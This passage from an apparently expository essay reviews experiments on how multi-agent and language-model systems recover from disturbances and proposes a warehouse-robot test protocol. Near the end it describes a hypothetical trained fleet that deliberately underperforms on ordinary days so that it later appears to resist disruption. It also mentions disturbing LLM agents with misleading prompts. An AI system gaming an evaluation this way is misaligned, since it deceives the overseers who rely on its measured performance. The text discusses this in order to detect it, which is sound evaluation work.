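The researchers tested several ways for the agents to communicate. In one, each agent broadcasts the experiences that surprised it most. If r is the reward an agent received and r̂ is the reward it expected, the surprise is |r − r̂|/r. A taxi that expected 10 points for a trip and got 4, because of a new wall, has a surprise of 6/4 = 1.5. It sends the details to the other taxis, which learn from them as if they had hit the wall themselves. In another method, the agents learn to send symbols that reduce the group's average surprise. The table compares groups that used this second method with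 groups that didn't communicate.

| World | Communication | Reward before the change | Share kept after a small change | Share kept after the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | No | 3.56 | 62% | 6% |
| Cleanup | Yes | 11.41 | 77% | 27% |
| Harvest | No | 128.18 | 64% | 25% |
| Harvest | Yes | 186.50 | 81% | 36% |
| Taxis | No | 141.35 | 67% | 27% |
| Taxis | Yes | 197.75 | 74% | 34% |

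Communication helped in every row of the table, but not every communication method worked as well. With one other method, taxi groups kept 67 percent of their reward after a small change, the same as groups that didn't communicate.

None of these groups kept 90 percent of its reward, so by this measure none would pass the recovery criterion. But the figures are averages over a period after the change that includes the time the agents spent relearning, so some groups may have returned to within 10 percent of their original reward later.

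In Cleanup, communication added fewer points of reward after the largest change than before it, but increased the reward by a larger factor. Multiplying the averages gives a reward after the change of about 3.1 with communication and 0.2 without it. These figures are approximate, because an average of ratios isn't a ratio of averages. Communication added about 7.9 points before the change, roughly tripling the reward, and about 2.9 points after it, multiplying the reward by about 14.

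The experiment shows that groups trained to communicate cope better with change than groups trained without communication. Those without it had 100,000 episodes to find ways of working without messages, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a group trained to communicate suddenly lost its messages.

Better recovery didn't require a common goal either. Each taxi earns its own fares, and its messages help the others as a traffic report helps rival drivers. The drivers all get round a closed road sooner without becoming one agent.

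### Apples that grow back

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared two kinds of group in a similar apple-picking world. In the first, each agent had its own neural network and had learned by trial and error to eat as many apples as possible. In the second, the language model GPT-4 chose each agent's actions from a written description of what that agent could see.

In the first set of tests, apples vanished once, twice or three times during a run. Each apple had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of disappearing, but at least one always stayed on every tree. The researchers compared four quantities with those in undisturbed runs: the number of apples per agent, the number of living trees per agent, how equally the agents ate, and how hungry they were. Scores generally fell as the losses became larger or more frequent, and they fell further for the GPT-4 groups.

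The GPT-4 groups did better with a different disturbance, in which two simple programs joined the group, picked apples without restraint for a while and then left. They scored higher than the trained groups however long the programs stayed. After the programs left, the number of apples in the GPT-4 groups moved back towards its normal course, while in the trained groups it kept changing at the same rate as before. However, each curve averages only five runs.

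One result looked like learning. When each apple had a 30 percent chance of vanishing, the trained groups scored higher after three losses than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the groups may have become more tolerant of disruption. But the scoring rule could produce a similar pattern by itself. The score for one disturbance is

J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b),

where t is the time at which the disturbance strikes, a is the time from then until the lowest point, and b is the time allowed for recovery after that. F and G are the group's performance in those two periods, as a share of its performance in an undisturbed run. The rule counts the time before the disturbance as perfect performance.

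Suppose a group works at half its normal level for 100 steps after each of two disturbances, one at step 50 and one at step 250. If t runs from the start of the experiment, the first score is (50 + 50)/150 = 0.67 and the second is (250 + 50)/350 = 0.86. The group did equally badly both times, but the second score is higher because more time had passed before the disturbance. The rule for combining scores then adds a bonus for the apparent improvement, which gives a total of 0.91. Starting t the same number of steps before each disturbance would remove this effect.

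Apples also grow back on their own, so if half of them vanish, their number may recover even if the agents don't change what they do. A group that moves at random is a useful control for this, and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, the 2026 successor to this work, includes one.

The follow-up study tests whether different rewards can make a group more resilient. The researchers scored and ranked 500 runs in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples. They used the ranking to derive a reward for the kinds of situation that were common in high-scoring runs. They then trained new agents on a mixture of this shared reward and a reward for each agent's own apples.

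In the main test, the researchers removed apples, then slowed their regrowth, then made one agent move at random for 150 steps. The agents with mixed rewards ate the last apple in only 13.2 percent of 500 runs. They scored significantly higher for resilience than agents rewarded only for their own apples, but not significantly higher than agents trained with QMIX, an existing method for training teams. The agents with mixed rewards also divided up the ground without exchanging messages, with one roaming widely and the other staying near the right-hand edge.

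The test with a randomly moving agent could have shown whether the other agent compensated. But the main score combines all three disturbances, so it doesn't show the effect of this one separately.

The researchers also tried a larger world with four agents and three trees, and removed apples once in each run. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Agents | Resilience score | Length of run, out of 2,000 steps | Runs in which they ate the last apple |
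|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for their own apples and a shared aim | 0.889 | 1,923 | 6 |
| Rewarded only for their own apples | 0.814 | 1,450 | 25 |
| Moving at random | 0.274 | 760 | 50 |

The random movers scored far lower, so regrowth alone can't explain the higher scores. But the difference between 0.889 and 0.814 was not statistically significant. In this experiment, the score distinguished agents with goals from aimless ones, but it didn't clearly distinguish a group with a partly shared goal from one in which every member worked for itself. A test of *integrated* agency needs to make that second distinction. Run length did differ significantly between those two groups, perhaps because it depended more directly on whether the agents used up their apples.

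### A drone flock with its memory disconnected

*Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory* (Beuria, 2026) tested whether a memory inside each drone would help a split flock rejoin. It simulated 200 drones flying through rows of obstacles, which sometimes split the flock.

Each drone steers partly by the headings of the neighbours it can see, and gives each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for a neighbour flying in a similar direction. The drone also stores a slowly changing number that tracks how well it and its neighbours have agreed lately. In the full version, a high number makes the drone give its neighbours more weight and steer away from obstacles more strongly. In a second version, the drone still updates the number, but the number doesn't affect its behaviour. A third version has no changing number.

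A split begins when the largest connected group contains less than 85 percent of the drones. It ends when the largest group again contains at least 85 percent, the headings of nearby drones agree closely, and both conditions have held for a set period. This closely resembles the recovery criterion, which also uses a band and a holding period, but here the band is 15 percent wide and has no upper edge.

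Beuria ran each version 30 times. The full version recovered from 18 of 23 splits, while the versions with a disconnected record and with no record each recovered from 13 of 19. Beuria also reports that the full version had a shorter mean recovery time than the other two, which both averaged 14.76 units. Those two should match, because a record that doesn't affect anything can't change how a drone flies. The comparison shows that any benefit comes from using the record and not just from keeping it.

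A benefit is much less certain. The full version recovered from 78 percent of its splits and the others from 68 percent. If the versions were equally good and the splits independent, chance would favour the full version by at least this much about 35 percent of the time. The full version also split more often, so it had 5 unrepaired splits to the others' 6. But a flock that has rejoined can split again, so more splits need not mean that it was more fragile.

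How function is measured matters here too. In one longer run of the full version, the largest group held 71 percent of the drones on average and 42 percent at one point. Yet the headings of nearby drones agreed almost perfectly throughout, averaging 0.993 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the drones had the same built-in direction of travel, so separate pieces of the flock flew in parallel. An experimenter who measured function by agreement between neighbours would hardly have noticed that the flock had broken up.

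The flocks without a working memory still recovered from about two thirds of their splits. One reason may be that the simulation pushes every drone gently towards the middle of a corridor. Two pieces of a flock that pass an obstacle on opposite sides will therefore drift towards each other, even if no drone in one piece can see any in the other. This would be recovery side by side. An experimenter could measure how much the push contributes by leaving it in place and stopping the drones from responding to their neighbours.

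Beuria's experiment removes a connection inside each drone and leaves the connections between drones intact. It can show whether memory helps individual drones rejoin the flock, but it doesn't test whether the flock is one agent.

### Language-model agents and built-in repairs

Programs built on language models often include routines for recovering from errors. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a standard engineering measure, to groups of such programs. The measure is the time it takes to notice that the group's reasoning has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out.

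An experiment by Or measured recovery time in a simulated workflow with three steps. The first step searches a collection of news articles and calculates how closely the best result matches the query. The second step reports a fault if the match score is below 0.6, and sometimes reports one at random. The third step picks one of four recovery routines by a weighted random draw and runs it with simulated delays. Over 200 runs, the median recovery time was 6.21 seconds.

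| Recovery routine | Number of runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Try the tool again | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Go back to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person to approve | 21 | 12.22 s |

The overall median depends on how often the program draws each routine. With the rest of the workflow unchanged, the median would be about 4.5 seconds if the program always retried the tool and about 12 seconds if it always asked a person. The 6.21-second median therefore mostly reflects the designer's choice of routines and delays. As Or acknowledges, the delays were controlled and the method still needs testing on real workflows.

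The procedure also has no separate step to check that the repair worked. Recovery time is the sum of the detection, decision and execution times, so a routine counts as a recovery once it has run. All 200 runs have a recovery time, and none counts as a failure. In the warehouse, this would be like stopping the clock when the robots finish planning a new route, without checking whether any parcels arrive.

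Or says the workflow spent about 8 percent of its time on recovery, but this conflicts with the paper's own formula. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, so the share of time in normal operation was

6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 0.52,

which leaves 48 percent for recovery. The 8 percent seems to come from a different quantity, 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077, which the paper proves to be a *lower* limit on the share of time in normal operation.

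One paper describes a group of programs as a single cognitive organism. This is an assumption behind the measure that the experiment doesn't test. A supervising program that restarts computers could just as easily produce a recovery time of six seconds.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, come closer to testing agency. They argue that a system must stay recognisably the same over time to count as a coherent agent, and they include recovery among their five measures of this. They ask an agent built on a language model to describe itself, disturb it, for instance with a misleading prompt, and then send it corrective prompts. Let D be the distance between the disturbed description and the original one, and let d be the distance that remains after k corrections. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the recovery score is

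R = 1 − d/D,

or zero if this is negative. If the disturbance moves the description a distance of 0.4 and three corrections bring it back to 0.1, the score is 0.75.

Five experiments tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The score after three corrections was 1 in one experiment and 0 in the other four, including the one designed to test recovery. In further tests that added a planning task, strong corrective prompts did restore the agent's identity.

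Those prompts come from outside the agent, so a high score doesn't show that the agent restores itself. To test whether it does, an experimenter could follow the misleading prompt with ordinary conversation that never mentions the agent's identity, and see whether the original description comes back.

Perrier and Bennett also found that an agent could plan well even when it had not recovered, as measured by its identity score. Whether such an agent passes a recovery test depends on whether function means keeping the same description or doing its task.

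The GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini results illustrate problems with measuring recovery. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so their results don't show how well current models recover.

### Which experiments tested the parts?

The experiments differ a great deal in how much they reveal about the parts and the links between them.

| Study | Did the disturbance stay in place? | Did it remove links between parts? | Did it measure compensation? | How did it measure recovery? |
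|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charbonneau and colleagues | Yes, the ants stayed away | No | Yes, for individual ants | Time until activity returned |
| Keren and colleagues | Apparently | No, but some groups never had them | No | Share of reward kept |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | No | No | No | Comparison with undisturbed runs |
| *Learning Incentive Structures* | No | No | Not separately | Comparison with undisturbed runs |
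| Beuria | No, the flock flew past the obstacles | No, only links inside each drone | No | Share of splits repaired, and time |
| Or | No | No | No | Time only |
| Perrier and Bennett | No | No | No | Distance from the original description |

Only the ant experiment measured compensation, and it did not change the links between the ants. Keren and colleagues varied communication, but they compared groups that had trained differently from the start. No study in the table used a crossed design that tested a working group with its links intact and then with them cut, so the results can't show whether a group recovers as one agent or its members recover individually.

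## What would a complete test look like?

A complete test would combine a crossed design with trials on systems that nobody considers agents. The protocol below is a proposal for the ten warehouse robots. Engineers, biologists and psychologists already use the individual steps, but no published experiment seems to combine them.

1. Write down every choice in advance and register it publicly. The system is the ten robots, their software and their radio. The main measure is parcels delivered per hour. Recovery means coming back to within 10 percent of an undisturbed control and staying there for ten minutes.
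2. Record two weeks of ordinary work, with the equipment for causing disturbances already installed.
3. Draw each disturbance and its starting time at random. The list contains a pallet that blocks the main aisle for five minutes, a pallet that stays there, a jammed radio, three dead charging points, four stopped robots and a moved loading bay.
4. Mix in sham disturbances, and some runs in which nobody touches anything.
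5. Keep people and machines outside the boundary from helping.
6. Record each robot's route, deliveries and messages, as well as the fleet's total.
7. Repeat the trials with fresh fleets, and put the comparison systems through the same schedule.

### Registration, baseline and randomisation

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse, so a researcher who was free to choose a combination after seeing the results could have reported any of these.

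Someone could still adjust the test until the fleet passes and then register only that version. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore disclose what they tried in pilot runs. They may also include planned changes, so in the warehouse test they might plan to block two aisles if blocking one lowers deliveries by less than 20 percent in the pilot.

The plan should also define which runs don't count. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes experiments on a simulated settlement in which a run was void if the apparatus had failed, under rules fixed beforehand. In the warehouse, a fire alarm that stops all work makes a trial void, but flat batteries count as a failure to recover. Without such a rule, experimenters may be tempted to discard failures as bad runs. Registering the plan also makes wrong predictions visible. The paper reports that the results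 refuted its central prediction twice, in opposite directions.

The equipment has to be in place before the baseline is recorded because it may slow the system down. In *Towards Availability Benchmarks*, Brown and Patterson (2000) tested how well groups of computer disks keep working when one goes wrong. They replaced one disk with a computer that imitated a disk and could produce faults on command. The imitation could write 41 percent less data than a real disk in the same time. If they had recorded the baseline with the original disk, some of that slowdown could have looked like damage from the faults.

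Random timing also keeps an experimenter from mistaking a return to the usual rate for an effect of the disturbance. If the experimenter waits for a good spell, say 110 parcels an hour, before dropping the pallet, deliveries will probably fall towards 100 even if the pallet does nothing. Running a control at the same time helps too, and engineers who deliberately disrupt working computer services do so routinely. They call their practice chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes it as experimenting on a system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions.

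*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix assigns faults at random. In a typical experiment, the platform picks 1 percent of users at random to experience a fault and another 1 percent as controls, and gives each group its own small set of servers. A coin toss could likewise decide which of two similar warehouses gets the pallet.

The experimenter should also cause losses in different ways. Basiri and colleagues made one Netflix service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, a failure the experiment hadn't covered. The choice of which robots to stop matters for the same reason. Leaf and Adams removed simulated robots 15, 35 or 60 percent of the way through a group decision, and the timing made no difference.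 They explain that they removed robots without regard to which site each one favoured, so the proportion favouring each site stayed the same. A test should therefore stop four robots at random in some trials and the four busiest in others.

Blocking outside repair is simple in principle. Brown and Patterson allowed no human help in tests with a single fault. Brown and Redlin, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Self-Healing Autonomic Systems*, had to get through 30 kinds of disturbance, so when a system couldn't recover, they added a fixed time penalty and let a script repair it. The warehouse test could also use scripted repairs between trials, as long as any trial that made one necessary counts as a failure. Brown and Redlin also point out that a system may work around a broken part without repairing it, which leaves the system weaker next time. Disturbing the fleet again after it recovers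 would help reveal this.

Individual records matter because totals can hide a complete failure. Basiri and colleagues note that if streaming failed entirely on one rare brand of television, Netflix's total count of successful streams would hardly change.

### Sham disturbances

A sham disturbance includes everything the experimenter does except the thing that should cause the loss. *Systematic review of clinical trials of cervical manipulation*, which examines treatments for neck pain, says that a control treatment in medicine should ideally have all the incidental effects of the real one and none of its direct benefits. For the blocked aisle, a worker could carry in the pallet but set it down beside the aisle. For the jammed radio, the experimenter could run the transmitter on a frequency the robots don't use.

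Suppose deliveries stay at 100 an hour when nobody touches anything, fall to 94 after a sham and fall to 60 after the real pallet. The blockage accounts for 34 of the 40 deliveries lost per hour, and the worker's visit accounts for the other 6, perhaps because the robots slow down near people.

The untouched runs are necessary because a sham can itself have effects. *Disentangling the Effects of Craniotomy and Traumatic Brain Injury in Experimental Models*, a review of animal research, concludes that sham surgery isn't biologically neutral and recommends also using untouched animals. Even untouched subjects may change. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a brain stimulation study with three groups: one received a current through electrodes, one wore electrodes with no current, and one received nothing. Response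 accuracy still changed for some people who received nothing, so the researchers had to be cautious about attributing such changes to the current.

Hunter and colleagues describe two other checks. One is a treatment that is sure to have an effect. If the experimenter stops all ten robots and the records still show deliveries, the records are wrong. The other is an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. A pallet in an aisle shouldn't change how many orders customers place, so a fall in orders would suggest that something else happened at the same time.

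Experiments that remove parts need a sham control too. In *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, researchers also removed a random fifth of the workers from some colonies. This disturbed the nest and shrank the colony without selecting workers by how active they were, and the remaining ants' average activity didn't change significantly.

### Three comparison systems

A pass means more if similar systems that aren't integrated agents fail. Each comparison system here rules out a different explanation.

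To check whether the robots are each recovering separately, the experimenter switches off their radios, gives them time to settle, and then disturbs them. If they compensate for stopped robots as well as the linked fleet does, the radio links don't explain the compensation. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, though. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, groups of people coped only slightly better when they could communicate, while groups of language-model agents depended heavily on communication. The people may have watched one another instead, and the language-model agents may have relied on messages without forming a single agent.

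Comparing the fleet with a fixed-rule controller can rule out the explanation that prepared responses are enough for recovery. The controller is a central program that never learns. It sends robots down the next open aisle, divides orders with a load balancer, and directs every parcel to one set of coordinates. It should use the same order list as the fleet, because the list can account for some of the recovery. When Marsden and colleagues killed and reset the minds of their simulated inhabitants in the middle of a task, the inhabitants' duties survived in a shared ledger, as they did when a language model replaced the minds. Warehouse robots that lose their memories might likewise resume work only because their tasks are still on the order list.

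An experimenter can check the test itself by running it on a passive system with a matched recovery curve. Suppose five conveyor belts carry parcels to the bay, and two of them, which carry 40 percent of the parcels, run through the main aisle. A pallet stops those two, and they slowly regain speed after someone removes it. The experimenter adjusts how quickly they regain speed until the average curve matches the fleet's after a five-minute blockage. If the full test gives the same verdict for the belts and the fleet, it has measured only the curve.

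All the systems should have similar spare capacity. Brown and Redlin warn that someone could add spare machines just to get a good score, so they require a report of the resources each system used.

### How many trials?

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether cutting the links lengthens recovery from 25 minutes to 37.5, a 1.5-fold difference. Recovery times are often lopsided, with a few very long ones, so it is better to compare their natural logarithms. The number of trials needed in each condition is about

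n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / (ln r)².

- r is the smallest ratio worth detecting, here 1.5, so ln r is 0.405.
- σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of recovery time, here 0.5. If the typical time is 25 minutes, about two thirds of trials then take between 15 and 41 minutes.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 percent level. If the links made no difference, 5 percent of experiments would still report one, in one direction or the other.
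- z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference if there is one.

This gives 2 × 2.80² × 0.5² / 0.405², or about 24 trials per condition. Detecting a 1.2-fold difference would take nearly 120. The formula assumes that every trial ends in recovery. An experimenter who expects some trials to run out of time needs a different method and usually more trials.

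The 24 trials also have to be independent, but repeated trials on one fleet aren't, because the same worn wheel slows every trial and the robots may learn from one trial to the next. If four fleets go through six trials each, and differences between fleets account for 30 percent of the variance in the logarithms, the 24 trials contain only as much information as 24/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 9.6 independent ones. Matching 24 independent trials would take ten fleets with six trials each.

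The ant researchers had 1,307 workers but only 20 colonies, five of which lost their most active workers. Ants in one colony share a nest and food, so the statistical analysis had to allow for differences between colonies. *Exposure of laboratory animals to small air ions* describes a related mistake, which is to use all the animals from one cage as controls and treat all those from another. Any difference between the groups might then come from the cages. For the same reason, a test shouldn't put all the linked fleets in one warehouse and all the unlinked fleets in another.

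Running more trials doesn't solve this problem. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 trials of each of 23 faults, with and without each safeguard, on a single system with six components. The results may be precise for that system but not apply to others. In *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017), one program gave correct results in 62 percent of 1,000 tests with random faults, but in 78 percent of 6,000. With 1,000 independent tests, chance would rarely shift the result by more than 3 percentage points, so the two sets of tests probably differed in some way other than size.

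### Reading the results

The following results are invented. Times are medians of 24 independent trials, each lasting three hours. In the compensation test, the experimenter stops two belts or four robots, which is 40 percent of each system's capacity. After the loading bay moves, only parcels that reach the new bay count.

| System | Recovery from a five-minute blockage | Recovery with the aisle still blocked | Compensation | Recovery after the bay moves | Verdict |
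|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belts | 18 min | None | 0% | None | Passive |
| Robots without links | 20 min | 34 min | 0% | 110 min | Independent parts |
| Fixed-rule controller | 17 min | 23 min | 80% | None | Coordinated, with a fixed target |
| Fleet under test | 18 min | 25 min | 80% | 40 min | Candidate for an integrated agent |

All four systems recover from the five-minute blockage in about the same time, so this result can't distinguish them. The belts fail when the pallet stays in place, because they can't resume until someone removes it.

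The robots without links each find a way round the pallet and eventually reach the new bay. Each may be an agent under the modest definition, but none takes over work from the stopped robots, so nothing suggests that the ten form one agent. With the aisle still blocked, they take 34 minutes, 1.36 times the fleet's 25. With 24 trials per system, the experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about 57 percent of the time, so compensation is safer evidence than the difference in times.

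The fixed-rule controller compensates as well as the fleet does, and its robots clearly depend on one another. But they keep taking parcels to where the bay used to be, because the controller can correct a route but not its target.

The fleet under test compensates, unlike the robots without links, and finds the new bay, unlike the controller. But a load balancer could also compensate, and robots that broadcast the new bay's position could produce the 40-minute result. The fleet's behavior is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that it is an integrated agent.

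Suppose another fleet produces the same results, but its engineers had trained it in simulation on blocked aisles, stopped robots and moving bays. Its case stays undecided, because it may have learned either a general way of coping or a separate response for each disturbance on the list.

### Systems trained on the test

Training can teach a system that isn't an agent to pass a recovery test. Machine-learning researchers guard against a similar problem by keeping some test data out of training. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments with AI agents often have no equivalent, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. For a recovery test, someone who doesn't work with the fleet could keep a secret list of disturbances and draw from it only after training has ended. The list might include reversed steering, swapped shelf labels or a bay that moves every half hour. A fleet that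 recovers in 20 minutes from disturbances it has practised and in 25 from secret ones has probably learned something general, while one that never recovers from the secret ones has probably learned only to handle those it practised. Once anyone publishes a secret disturbance, engineers can train on it, so each round of testing needs new ones.

Training can also teach a fleet to exploit the scoring rule. Suppose the engineers reward it for returning to within 10 percent of its baseline. It could learn to deliver only 70 parcels an hour on ordinary days, although it could manage 100. If a pallet then limits it to 65, it is still within 10 percent of its baseline and seems to have resisted the disturbance. To catch this, the experimenter should measure how much the fleet can deliver when it is rewarded for delivering as much as possible, and use a baseline from before the engineers knew about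 the test.

### Cost and harm

Running each of the four tests 24 times on each of the four systems takes 384 trials, and sham and untouched runs add another 192. At three hours each, the 576 trials would take 72 days of continuous work in one warehouse. If the number rose to 60 per condition and each fleet went through six trials, the work would take 180 days and need ten separate fleets. It makes sense to run the whole protocol in simulation first and then repeat only the most informative comparisons with real robots.

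Vaccaro argues that the low cost of simulation is a reason to register the plan, because it makes it easy to keep trying until something works. She is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes as seeing little point in registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds.

A disturbance to a working system can also hurt the people who rely on it. Netflix runs its experiments only during office hours, stops them automatically if customers suffer too much, and never lets them affect more than 5 percent of the traffic in a region. A warehouse could adopt similar limits, but stopping trials early affects the results because the worst trials are the most likely to be stopped. The experimenter should therefore keep those trials in the results as censored recovery times.

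Preparing living systems for a test can harm them even before the disturbance. The ant researchers painted each worker to identify it, and estimated that this killed fewer than 5 percent, although they didn't track deaths systematically. For animals that can suffer, an experimenter would need a strong reason to repeat a harmful disturbance 24 times, and an even stronger one to add sham operations.

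Many of these disturbances would be unacceptable to impose on people, such as jamming a hospital's telephones to test whether the hospital is an agent. Volunteers can agree to a disrupted game or exercise, but they may behave differently when little is at stake. Researchers can also study disruptions that happen anyway, such as Alice's departure from the Gentoo volunteers, but they can't randomize the timing or add a sham disturbance. If someone leaves because a group is already in trouble, the trouble that follows may have little to do with the departure.
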